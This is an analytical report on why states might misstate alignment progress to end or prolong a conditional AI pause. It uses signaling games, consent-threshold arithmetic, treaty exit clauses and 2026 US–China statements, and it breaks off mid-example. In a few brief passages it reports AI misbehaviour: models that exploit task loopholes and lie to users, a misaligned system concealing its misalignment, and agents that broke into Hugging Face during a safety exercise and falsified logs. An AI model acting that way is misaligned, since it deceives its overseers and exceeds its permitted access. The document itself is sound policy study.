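# Incentives for states to overstate or understate alignment progress under a conditional AI pause

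## What is a conditional AI pause, and what would end it?

A conditional AI pause is an agreement between states to halt or cap the training of the most capable AI systems until a stated condition is met. The condition usually concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. No such pause exists, but researchers and campaigners have published several designs for one. These designs specify what to stop in much more detail than when to resume.

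Ending a conditional pause is difficult because someone has to declare that the condition has been met, and the states that know most about their own AI systems will also have the most at stake in that decision. A state that wants to resume training has a reason to exaggerate how safe its systems are, while a state that would lose ground once training resumed has a reason to dispute even a true claim of safety. No such pause is in force, so nobody has observed either behavior. Researchers can only study the problem in advance, using theory, the record of other treaties and what they have learned about testing AI models.

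The *resumption condition* is what someone must show before the limit on training is raised or removed. A *readiness claim* is a state's statement that alignment is now good enough to raise or remove that limit.

### What a pause would limit

An AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. In training, an automated process repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does well at the tasks its developers set. Frontier training is the training of the most capable models of the day. Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of elementary calculations it uses (floating-point operations, or FLOP), and a run with more FLOP tends to produce a more capable model. A very large run also needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. A *training cap* is a limit on the FLOP that any one run may use.

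There is little agreement on where to set the ceiling. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed regulatory thresholds from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold range. One of the strictest complete designs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to be catastrophic. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, so some existing models already exceed their cap.

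A cap on the size of training runs is an imperfect proxy for danger, because better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the cap five years into a pause would produce a model as capable as one from a run 243 times as large at the start ($3^5$). They therefore want to restrict research into algorithms as well as the size of training runs.

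Alignment has no unit of measurement comparable to the FLOP for computation. Developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, and they cannot tell from its weights how it will act in situations unlike its training. Scher and colleagues point to current models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts. *Alignment progress* therefore has to include both better methods for making systems do what their developers intend and better ways of showing that the methods worked, since a state might have good methods and still be unable to show it.

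Inspectors could check compliance with the cap by looking at chips, but the decision to lift it would depend on a judgement about alignment progress, which is much harder to observe.

One reason to write down a rule for ending a pause is that a pause gives up whatever benefits more capable systems would have brought. Most designs treat the pause as temporary for that reason. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that researchers have paid little attention to how such an agreement would weaken or end, and that some people see the lack of consensus on this as a barrier to reaching an agreement.

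Leaving the matter out of the treaty would not leave it open, either. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, the parties to a treaty can end it at any time if all of them consent, and a treaty with no exit provision generally gives no single party a right to withdraw. A pause with no stated end would thus hand every signatory a veto over lawful resumption, however far alignment had come. (The convention makes an exception for a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks one likely trigger would be an outside state with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories have.)

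### The end conditions on offer

The MIRI authors want their halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They say the details of what would lift it "remain open to debate", but the conditions "may include" an alignment research field with a years-long record of solving its problems, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, a globally monitored AI development project, and "an established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods". ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. World leaders might add their own requirements, for instance on unemployment or the concentration of power.

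"Consensus" is the key term in that list, but the passage doesn't specify whose consensus would count or how much dissent would break it. If each state's own scientists count, a government that opposes resumption could prevent it by getting its scientists to dissent. Experts would also have to agree on methods for aligning superintelligence when, if the pause had worked, nobody had built one. They would be extrapolating from weaker systems, and honest experts can disagree about how far to extrapolate. Consensus is also a condition in a public statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. The statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in."

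The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is conditional in a different sense, because its condition starts the pause. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, first proposed it in a Time essay in late 2024. Signatories, including at least the US and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came "too close to loss of control". AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test models, would decide when AI had reached that point.

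In the fuller version, Scholefield and colleagues require these institutes to be convinced that a model above a compute threshold does not pose an unacceptable risk. If an institute finds that it does, the state concerned must ensure that development pauses. Their recommendations contain no separate rule for resuming, which implies that work on the model restarts when the institutes reverse their finding.

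The Time essay comes closer to a condition for resuming development. More general systems could go ahead if a lab showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, "say, 0.002% per year", which the essay gives as the safety threshold for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite a US goal for reactors that is five times looser, a chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. The choice of figure probably doesn't matter much, because there is no established way to check whether a lab meets either one. Scholefield and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to build valid, reliable and comprehensive evaluations of AI models.

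Choosing the judge is also difficult, because some evaluations need deep access to a model's inner workings and staff with security clearances. An institute may be able to run those only on models from its own country. Scholefield and colleagues conclude that the institutes would probably have to recognise one another's results. In a pause between the United States and China, Washington would then be asked to accept a Chinese public body's finding about a Chinese model, and Beijing to accept an American body's finding about an American one.

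Plan A, the most recent of the three, is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in *AI 2040* in July 2026. In it, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

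Plan A has several stages, which Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Both countries move nearly all their AI chips into data centres that the other side can audit. From the early 2030s they train more capable systems under a ceiling on capabilities, which they raise together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as the most brilliant humans, keep them under heavy guard, and put them to work on alignment. Alexander allows about ten years for this work, though in the scenario it finishes around 2040. The pause ends once people are "very certain" that the AIs are fully aligned, and governments then give them final say over such things as nuclear weapons. Going on to superintelligence requires a higher standard of proof.

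Alexander leaves it to the scenario's supplements to speculate about what a trustworthy result would look like. If none arrives, the pause can go on indefinitely, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary. But *Introducing Plan A* gives several reasons not to wait too long. Arms control treaties tend to collapse within a few decades. A state might have hidden about 1.5% of its chips and be using them to catch up. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let small laboratories carry out dangerous training. Alexander concludes that the signatories should aim to get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

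That adds time pressure to the condition, so late in such a pause a government would have reasons unrelated to alignment to accept a fairly weak claim of readiness. Each increase in the ceiling is also a small resumption, so under Plan A the two states would have to agree on what is safe enough many times, well before the long pause began.

The campaign group PauseAI is at the far end of the range. Its proposal accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case the group says nobody should ever train such systems. It says that even controllable systems would need strong democratic control before anyone built them. A state that took this position could accept all of its rival's technical claims and still refuse to end the pause.

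### Relaxing an agreement and ending it

Finke distinguishes two meanings of "ending the pause." He assumes an agreement that limits the computing power used to train an AI. Meeting a *relaxation condition* (the same as a resumption condition) raises that limit, and meeting a *termination condition* ends the agreement permanently. Finke treats termination as a special case of relaxation, because a high enough limit is equivalent to no limit, and he expects a series of gradual increases.

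Gradual increases lower the stakes of each decision, but mistakes are still hard to reverse, because lowering a cap again does not undo training that has already happened. Scher and colleagues point out that once someone has trained a system whose use could cause catastrophic harm, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which would require more invasive measures.

A treaty can make its limits easy to relax but have almost no provisions for ending. One example is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a halt. The draft has the same $10^{24}$ FLOP cap as the MIRI agreement, and a 15-member Executive Council can change the cap by majority vote. The treaty has unlimited duration, and its article on duration lists no alignment finding that would end it. Any party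 can block an amendment to the main text by objecting. A state may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give up or disable its large chip clusters as part of withdrawing.

That follows the pattern of older treaties. Finke reviewed the exit provisions of agreements on nuclear weapons, missile defence, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer. He found dates and notice periods, but no criteria that would void a whole treaty once met. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the US and the Soviet Union ran for 15 years with an option to extend. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any party give two years' notice, without stating a reason, after a minimum term of around 14 years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date and let either side leave over "extraordinary events", as the Biological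 Weapons Convention still does.

Finke chose this small sample for its resemblance to an AI agreement, so treaties outside it may have such a clause. The sample does suggest why drafters avoid them. Nobody can dispute that a date has passed, and a state that invokes extraordinary events can act on its own judgement without the others' approval, so neither device requires rivals to agree on a fact. A pause that ends when alignment is good enough would require them to agree that it is. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work to satisfy that condition regardless of its intent, while other actors might spend resources on keeping the agreement in place after development had become safe.

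### Signaling games

In game theory, a *signaling game* is the standard model for cases where one side knows something the other does not and has an interest in what the other comes to believe. The informed side, the *sender*, says or does something, and the uninformed side, the *receiver*, draws a conclusion and responds. The sender's private information is called its *type*.

Suppose someone is selling a used car. The seller (the sender) knows whether the car is sound or has a bad engine (the type), but the buyer (the receiver) does not. Half of such cars are sound. A buyer would pay \$6,000 for a car they knew was sound and \$4,000 for one they knew had a bad engine.

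If the seller can only talk, sellers of both types will call the car sound, because saying so costs nothing and both want the higher price. In this outcome, called *pooling*, every type sends the same signal, so the buyer learns nothing from it. The buyer still thinks the chance of a sound car is one half and offers \$5,000. Owners of sound cars lose out even though they told the truth.

Now suppose the seller can promise to pay for any engine failure in the first year, at \$3,000 a time. Sound engines fail 10% of the time and bad ones 80%, so the promise costs the owner of a sound car \$300 on average and the owner of a bad car \$2,400. If buyers take the promise as proof of a sound car, it raises the price by \$2,000. The owner of a sound car therefore gains \$1,700 by making it, while the owner of a bad car would lose \$400 and doesn't make it. This outcome is *separating*, meaning that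 the two types behave differently and buyers can tell them apart by what they do. (The sums ignore what the cover itself is worth to the buyer.) The promise has to be expensive enough to deter owners of bad cars. If a repair cost only \$1,000, the promise would cost them \$800, less than the \$2,000 it adds to the price, so both types would make it and buyers could no longer tell them apart.

Claims can also be partly informative. Let $p$ be the buyer's initial probability that the car is sound, $a$ the probability that the owner of a sound car makes the claim, and $b$ the probability that the owner of a bad one does. Bayes' rule gives the buyer's new estimate:

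$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{claim}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

When $a = b$, the estimate stays at $p$ (pooling). When $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, it rises to 1 (separating). If every owner of a sound car and half the owners of bad cars make the claim, a buyer who initially put the chance of a sound car at one half raises it to two thirds. How much the receiver learns from a claim depends on how often the wrong type would make it, even when the right type is sincere.

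Under a conditional pause, the sender is the state that makes a readiness claim, and its type is whether its alignment methods are ready. The receiver is the other signatory, which then agrees or refuses to raise the cap.

Unlike a used-car buyer, who is glad to learn that a car is sound, a state that receives a claim of alignment progress may be worse off if the claim is true, because its rival would gain more from resumption. Here, a state is *eager* if it would accept resumption at a higher level of risk than its rival would, and *reluctant* if it would accept resumption only at low risk, or never. A reluctant state may not want to be convinced by its rival's claim of progress.

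The other difference is that the seller knows the car's condition, while a government may not know whether its own AI systems are aligned. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo worries that a capable, misaligned system could work out that it is misaligned and conceal this until concealment no longer mattered. A government with such a system could make a false readiness claim in good faith.

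## Which states would gain from misstating alignment progress?

A state gains from misstating alignment progress only if the misstatement could change the decision about resuming training and the state would prefer the new decision. Both conditions depend on how much risk each state would accept to resume.

### How much risk a state would accept

Let $p$ be the probability that resuming training leads to a catastrophe that harms both states. If training resumes and goes well, a state gains $B$ compared with staying in the pause. If it ends in catastrophe, the state loses $L$. Counting the pause as zero, the expected payoff from resumption is

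$$(1-p)B - pL$$

The state prefers to resume whenever this is positive, which means whenever

$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

The fraction on the right is the state's *consent threshold*, the highest probability of catastrophe at which it still prefers resumption to the pause. Suppose two states would each lose 80 units in a catastrophe. An eager state that stands to gain 20 units accepts a risk of up to 20/100, or 20%. A reluctant state that stands to gain only 5 units accepts up to 5/85, or about 5.9%. (The units are arbitrary, and these are illustrations. Nobody has measured $B$ or $L$ for a real government.)

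| Probability of catastrophe | Eager state's payoff from resuming | Reluctant state's payoff from resuming |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | +17 | +2.45 |
| 10% | +10 | −3.5 |
| 30% | −10 | −20.5 |

Both states want to resume if the risk is 3%, and neither does if it is 30%. Their interests conflict only when the risk is between 5.9% and 20%, so a state can gain from lying only in that range. If the true risk is 10% and the eager state persuades its rival that the risk is only 4%, the eager state gains 10 units and its rival loses 3.5.

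An eager state would gain from overstating progress only if it privately considered the risk of resuming acceptable. A government willing to accept up to a 20% chance of catastrophe would expect to lose by resuming at 30%, so it would have no reason to pretend that its methods were ready. This limit isn't very reassuring, because the same government would still gain by hiding a 15% chance, and its private estimate could be far too low.

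A state reluctant to end the pause may not need to lie if it has a veto, since it can simply refuse. It has a reason to understate alignment progress if the treaty obliges it to agree once the resumption condition is met, or if a third party makes the decision. Even a state with a veto may have a reason to lie, since openly refusing out of self-interest might give its rival an excuse to leave the agreement.

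$B$ includes what a state loses when its rival gets ahead. If a safe resumption would leave a state worse off than the pause, $B$ is negative and the state prefers the pause at any level of risk. Such a state gains from disputing every readiness claim, even true ones.

A state's threshold also rises when the pause itself harms it. If a state loses $c$ by staying in the pause, it consents to resuming when $p$ is below $(B+c)/(B+L)$. With $c = 5$, the reluctant state's threshold doubles to 11.8% and the eager state's rises to 25%. *Introducing Plan A* raises worries about hidden chips and decaying treaties, which would have this effect. Two governments could then become willing to resume without any advance in alignment, and a generous claim about readiness would suit them both.

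### Four kinds of misstatement

An eager state's simplest option is to overstate its own progress. It can do this without inventing anything, for example by reporting only the tests its models passed.

Understating one's own progress sounds self-defeating, but a state could have at least three motives for it. One is to hide capability. Researchers show that an alignment method works by applying it to a model, and an impressive result may reveal how capable that model is. A state with a secret model above the cap would have to keep quiet about the alignment work done on it. American analysts already entertain suspicions of this kind. China says that it concentrates on practical applications of AI, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in an interview with the Los Angeles Times in May 2026, described people in the field wondering whether this was "a fake out for an AGI program hidden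 in the mountains". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.)

A state that would lose from resumption might also understate its progress to prolong the pause. If the agreement ends when alignment is good enough, such a state can keep a good method secret. This is probably the hardest misstatement to catch, since inspectors would be looking for a result that nobody had announced.

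The remaining motive is to obtain help. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which a lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can sometimes sustain itself, but that when the rewards of winning are high, whether it can depends on the size of the gap between the two states. A state that wanted the leader's discoveries would therefore have a reason to misstate how far behind it was. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in US-China diplomacy, in which Beijing claims to be behind and secures concessions, and gives China's entry into the World Trade Organization as an example of a deal Washington came to regret. Such a claim can also be true. The same article reports that leaders of China's top AI laboratories have complained openly of a shortage of computing power.

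A reluctant state can also dispute its rival's progress. It only has to keep the estimated risk above its own threshold, and it can often do that by asking for another test, without proving that the rival's methods fail.

Some objections of this kind are reasonable. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which each player can use the most powerful version of a technology available to it, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Making the powerful version safer reduces the risk each time it is used, but also tempts players to use it. In one example with fairly low hostility between the players, both use the most powerful version at every stage if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Above about 20%, both wait while one of them is behind, and if the laggard catches up they use only the weaker version. Reducing the chance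 of disaster per attempt from 21% to 16% can therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. A state could accept all of its rival's technical findings and still sincerely argue that partial progress was a reason to keep the pause.

The oddest of the four moves is to exaggerate a rival's progress. An eager government might do this to persuade its own public that the pause is about to end anyway and the country must prepare. It might also endorse a rival's weak readiness claim, because raising a shared cap would free both. A government that sincerely overestimates its rival can do similar damage. Trager (2024) notes in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* that such a state may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. Stafford and colleagues mention the atomic bomb, which the United States developed partly out of fear that Nazi Germany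 was working on one.

### Ahead or behind

It is tempting to assume that the leading state will be eager and the lagging state reluctant. The payoffs in Stafford and colleagues' model show when this is right. A disaster costs each player 1. The winner of the race gets 0 and the loser gets $-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity, or how much a player minds the other's victory. If nobody ever wins, each gets $-q$, which is a smaller loss than losing the race. Their model contains no pause, but a lasting pause resembles that endless stalemate. On that reading, a state with a probability $w$ of winning consents when

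$$p < \frac{q-(1-w)e}{1-(1-w)e}$$

With $q = 0.2$ and $e = 0.25$, a leader with a 60% chance of winning accepts a risk of up to 11.1%, and the laggard, with a 40% chance, accepts up to 5.9%. The assumption holds in this case. But if enmity rises to 0.6, the numerator is negative for both, and even the leader prefers the pause at any level of risk, because a 40% chance of losing is too high at that level of enmity.

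The calculation treats the chance of winning as fixed, but a pause can change it. If the pause lets the laggard catch up, the laggard's odds improve the longer it waits, so it has a reason to dispute readiness claims for now. The leader, meanwhile, wants to resume before it loses its advantage. If the pause freezes the gap, waiting doesn't improve the laggard's odds, and it has to choose between staying in second place and racing from behind.

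Whether a state would gain from overstating or understating progress depends largely on the design of the pause. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research group broadly sympathetic to Plan A, points out that the plan would bring China close to the United States. It would make algorithms public and let total computing power keep growing. In the scenario, the United States has 80% of the world's AI computing power before the deal and China has 8%. By 2040 the shares are 35% and 20%, so the US advantage falls from about ten to one to less than two to one. Forethought leans towards a different pause, which would ban new chip factories and data centres and let software advance slowly, keeping the hardware gap closer to its present size. China could reasonably want Plan A's pause to last and the alternative to end soon, even if its view of alignment were the same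 in both cases.

A laggard's behaviour also depends on how far behind it is. In the model in Stafford and colleagues' *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard with little chance of winning waits, even if it hates the leader. A more capable and highly hostile laggard will gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand, because it has no other way to win. The shared risk can therefore fall when such a laggard catches up. Such a state might be more eager than the leader to end a pause, at least if the pause seemed likely to lock in its disadvantage.

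There is some weak experimental evidence on this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants who chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their chance of a setback. The researchers had predicted in advance that a maximum risk of 90% instead of 60% would make people more careful, but it made no detectable difference. In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. They also chose it more when they were behind, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis ($p = 0.048$ and $p = 0.113$). The participants also weren't governments, and the setback hurt only the person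 who took the risk.

### Why beliefs about capability matter at the restart

A misstatement made during a pause could affect how carefully states behave after it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offer a simple model of this. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1, which is also its probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. As before, $e$ measures enmity. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses

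$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team. A leader with a margin of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6 takes half the available precautions, and a disaster follows half the time.

Armstrong and colleagues do not model lying, but their formula suggests how it might affect the risk of disaster. If the second team convinces this leader that the gap is only 0.15, the leader halves its precautions and the risk rises from 50% to 75%. Exaggerating a rival's capability within one's own government has the same effect. Understating one's own capability has the opposite effect, since a leader that feels secure can be more careful.

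More honest information can raise the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model. For two teams with maximum enmity, whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, their formulas give a risk of zero if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A state could therefore justify keeping its capabilities secret as a way to reduce the risk for everyone. But the result is sensitive to the model's assumptions. Trager notes that a state that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk.

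In these models the prize is fixed, but a long pause could make it larger. Forethought's main objection to Plan A concerns the chips that states would accumulate while software progress is on hold. More chips would speed up an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do the same work faster, and progress escapes human control. Forethought estimates that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and it uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so an uncontrolled restart in 2033 would run $5^2 = 25$ times as fast as one at the start of the pause, and one in 2040 would run $5^4$, or roughly 600, times as fast. Progress that would have taken a year at the start would take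 about two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040.

Forbidden algorithms would also accumulate. Under Plan A, companies can research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A state that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden ones at once.

For the payoff rule, this means that the numbers change even if alignment stands still. The winner of a fast restart might gain a decisive advantage within days, which increases $B$ for a state that expects to win and lowers it, perhaps below zero, for one that expects to lose. The thresholds move apart, and a lie covers a wider range of risks. The value of $p$ probably changes too, because people would have less time to notice a mistake and correct it. An alignment method that justified a readiness claim in 2033 might not justify the same claim in 2040. (The speed estimates are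 rough. Forethought itself allows that a shortage of computing power might prevent a software-driven explosion on the default path, in which case the stockpile would create a danger that did not previously exist.)

The stockpile also gives a state that plans to cheat a reason to overstate alignment progress in general. Plan A deters cheating by placing each side's data centres where the other can destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat and lose its own data centres too. The threat is credible only while both governments firmly believe that a fast intelligence explosion carries an unacceptable risk. Good news about alignment, true or false, weakens that belief. A state could therefore benefit from exaggerating progress even if it never asks its rival to raise the cap.

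### What laboratories tell their own governments

A government may not know how much alignment progress has been made, and so what to misstate, until someone reports it. In the United States, private companies train the most capable models, so both readiness claims and bad news would begin as a company's report about its own work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in autumn 2026 that both governments would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious AI incidents before they could notify each other of any.

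Companies that profit from training larger models are eager in the same sense as eager states, and their reports can become weaker evidence when governments pass them on. Suppose a laboratory always reports that its methods are ready when they are, and also does so half the time when they aren't. If its government passes on every report faithfully, a rival that initially thought the methods were 50% likely to be ready should raise its estimate to 67%, as in the used-car example. Now suppose the government also turns half of the negative reports into positive ones. An unready laboratory then produces a readiness claim 75% of the time, and the rival should raise its estimate only to 57%. The rival sees only the government's statement, so it can't tell whether the laboratory or the government exaggerated.

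A laboratory can also be wrong about its own systems. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. A laboratory that relied on such logs could unintentionally mislead its government.

Governments could check their laboratories' reports, but rivalry makes them less willing to. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes an influential argument that racing ahead without safety measures makes a country more secure. Officials who accept this argument have little reason to look for faults in an encouraging safety report. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing promotes secrecy, which hinders robust public debate about the risks. Secrecy also means fewer outsiders can notice an exaggeration.

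### Evidence that governments shade their figures

Nobody can observe how governments report alignment progress under a pause, but economists have studied how they report economic growth. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth figures with satellite records of night-time light, which rises with economic activity and which a statistics office can't easily fake. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, Martinez used data from 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. The same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. His main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% would be reported as 2.7%.

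A difference like that could have innocent causes, such as different kinds of economy, but Martinez found that the many country characteristics he checked did not account for it. The gap was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints, as one would expect if somebody was adjusting the numbers. In an earlier version, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (2018), his examples were years of low growth, the run-up to elections and the period after a country became ineligible for foreign aid. One explanation for the last example is that governments hold back from exaggerating while aid depends on being poor, and start once it no longer does. If so, the same governments adjust their reports in whichever direction benefits them.

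The study supports the general claim that official figures respond to incentives. It is weaker evidence of how large the distortion would be for alignment. Martinez compared autocracies with democracies, so his method doesn't show that democracies report honestly, and neither Washington nor Beijing can use it to defend its own claims. He could also measure the exaggeration only because satellite images of night-time light provided a second source, and alignment progress has no equivalent source.

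### What Washington and Beijing said in 2026

Neither government has proposed a conditional pause or made a readiness claim. Their leaders' statements in 2026 give only indirect evidence about what each government would want from a pause.

American leaders talked mostly about winning. President Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins", according to *Bessent*, Frudd's (2026) report for the Epoch Times. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) He told a Fox News reporter that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, also in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but conceded that the technology had "some bad elements".

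Chinese leaders talked more about coordination. Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July. The Chinese foreign ministry said that when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he urged the two countries to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism.

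The two governments agreed on some modest steps. After a summit in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear what kind of incident would count (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. Reuters expected the leaders to meet again in Miami in mid-December (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026).

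From these statements alone, it is plausible that the United States is the eager state and China the reluctant one, but the statements are ambiguous. A government might call for coordination because it fears losing control of AI, or because it is behind and wants its rival to slow down. The American statements are just as hard to interpret. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He was talking about cyberattacks that use those models, not alignment, but his remarks show how easily a complaint about a rival's safety can support a policy of keeping ahead. Motives would be just as hard to judge in a dispute over a readiness claim.

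Descriptions of the American lead differ in emphasis. Trump said that the United States was leading "by a lot", and Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA quoted in the autumn, agreed that the United States had an advantage but thought China was close enough to believe it could catch up. If McGuire is right, Beijing's attitude to a pause would depend heavily on whether the pause's design let China catch up.

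### Honest disagreement

Two states can disagree about resumption without either misstating anything. Suppose both have a threshold of 10%, but one honestly puts the risk at 5% and the other at 15%, so the second refuses to resume. Now suppose the reluctant state from the first example, whose threshold is 5.9%, privately puts the risk at 8% but reports 15%, because 8% might not persuade a neutral panel. It also refuses. An observer who hears only the refusal and the reported figure can't tell the honest state from the dishonest one.

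Something similar happened when the two governments met in Geneva in 2024. The Chinese delegates dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thinks the disagreement was largely sincere. He believes Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming, so loss of control seemed abstract to them. He also says they tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that Beijing is as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it claims.

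Each of them can point to evidence. The Chinese state has directed computing power towards particular applications, which fits Sullivan's account, since spending is harder to fake than an opinion. But a country short of chips and money might do the same whatever it believed, and Remler thinks China fell behind because it lacked the means, not by choice. Xi's emphasis on human control in 2026 doesn't settle the question either. Chinese officials may have changed their minds after Anthropic's Mythos model, which alarmed both governments that spring, or they may have seen an advantage in talking about risk.

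A government's interests can also bias its estimate without anyone lying. Serious researchers disagree about how dangerous a restart would be, so ministers can appoint advisers whose views suit them and report the advice accurately. No one could catch such a government in a lie, because every official involved would believe what they said.

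## Why would a bare claim of readiness not be believed?

A readiness claim without evidence is *cheap talk*, a statement that carries no direct penalty for the speaker and that nobody can check. (*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with the other standard case, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie.) A rival can learn something from the claim only if an unready state would be less likely to make it than a ready one.

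### Fearon's argument

The best-known treatment of this problem in international relations is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), on why rational governments ever fight when both sides would be better off agreeing to the eventual outcome in advance and avoiding the losses of war. Ignorance of each other's strength or resolve only partly explains this, because governments could tell each other what they know. But they also want a good deal, so they have reasons to exaggerate or hide their strength, and each side knows this.

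Fearon shows the effect in a simple model. A threatened state can first announce what it would fight for. A rival then decides how much of a disputed territory to take, and the threatened state either accepts the loss or goes to war. Setting aside cases where the rival picks the amount at random, if the threatened state loses nothing by making an announcement, the rival takes the same amount whatever it hears, and war is as likely as it would be without one. If some announcement did lead the rival to take less, the threatened state would make it whether or not it was willing to fight, so the announcement would carry no information.

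His main historical example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austro-Hungarian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but German leaders gave it little weight because Russia had reason to say this even if it were bluffing. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, to conceal how strongly Germany supported Austria's plans.

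Before the war between Russia and Japan in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff, who knew much more about both armies, put the odds at about even. Fearon argues that Japan could not have corrected the Russian estimate, because Russia had no reason to believe announcements about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. A state with working alignment methods could face the same problem if it could convince its rival only by revealing the methods.

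### When a claim fails and when it works

The eager and reluctant states from the payoff rule, with consent thresholds of 20% and 5.9%, show how this applies to a pause. Suppose resuming carries a 2% risk of catastrophe if the eager state's methods are ready and a 15% risk if they are not. The eager state knows whether they are ready, while the reluctant state thinks there is a 60% chance that they are.

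| Eager state's methods | Risk | Eager state's payoff from resuming | Reluctant state's payoff from resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | 2% | +18 | +3.3 |
| Unready | 15% | +5 | −7.75 |
| Unready, in a more dangerous case | 30% | −10 | −20.5 |

With an unready risk of 15%, the eager state wants to resume either way, so it claims readiness either way. The rival learns nothing and works with its average estimate:

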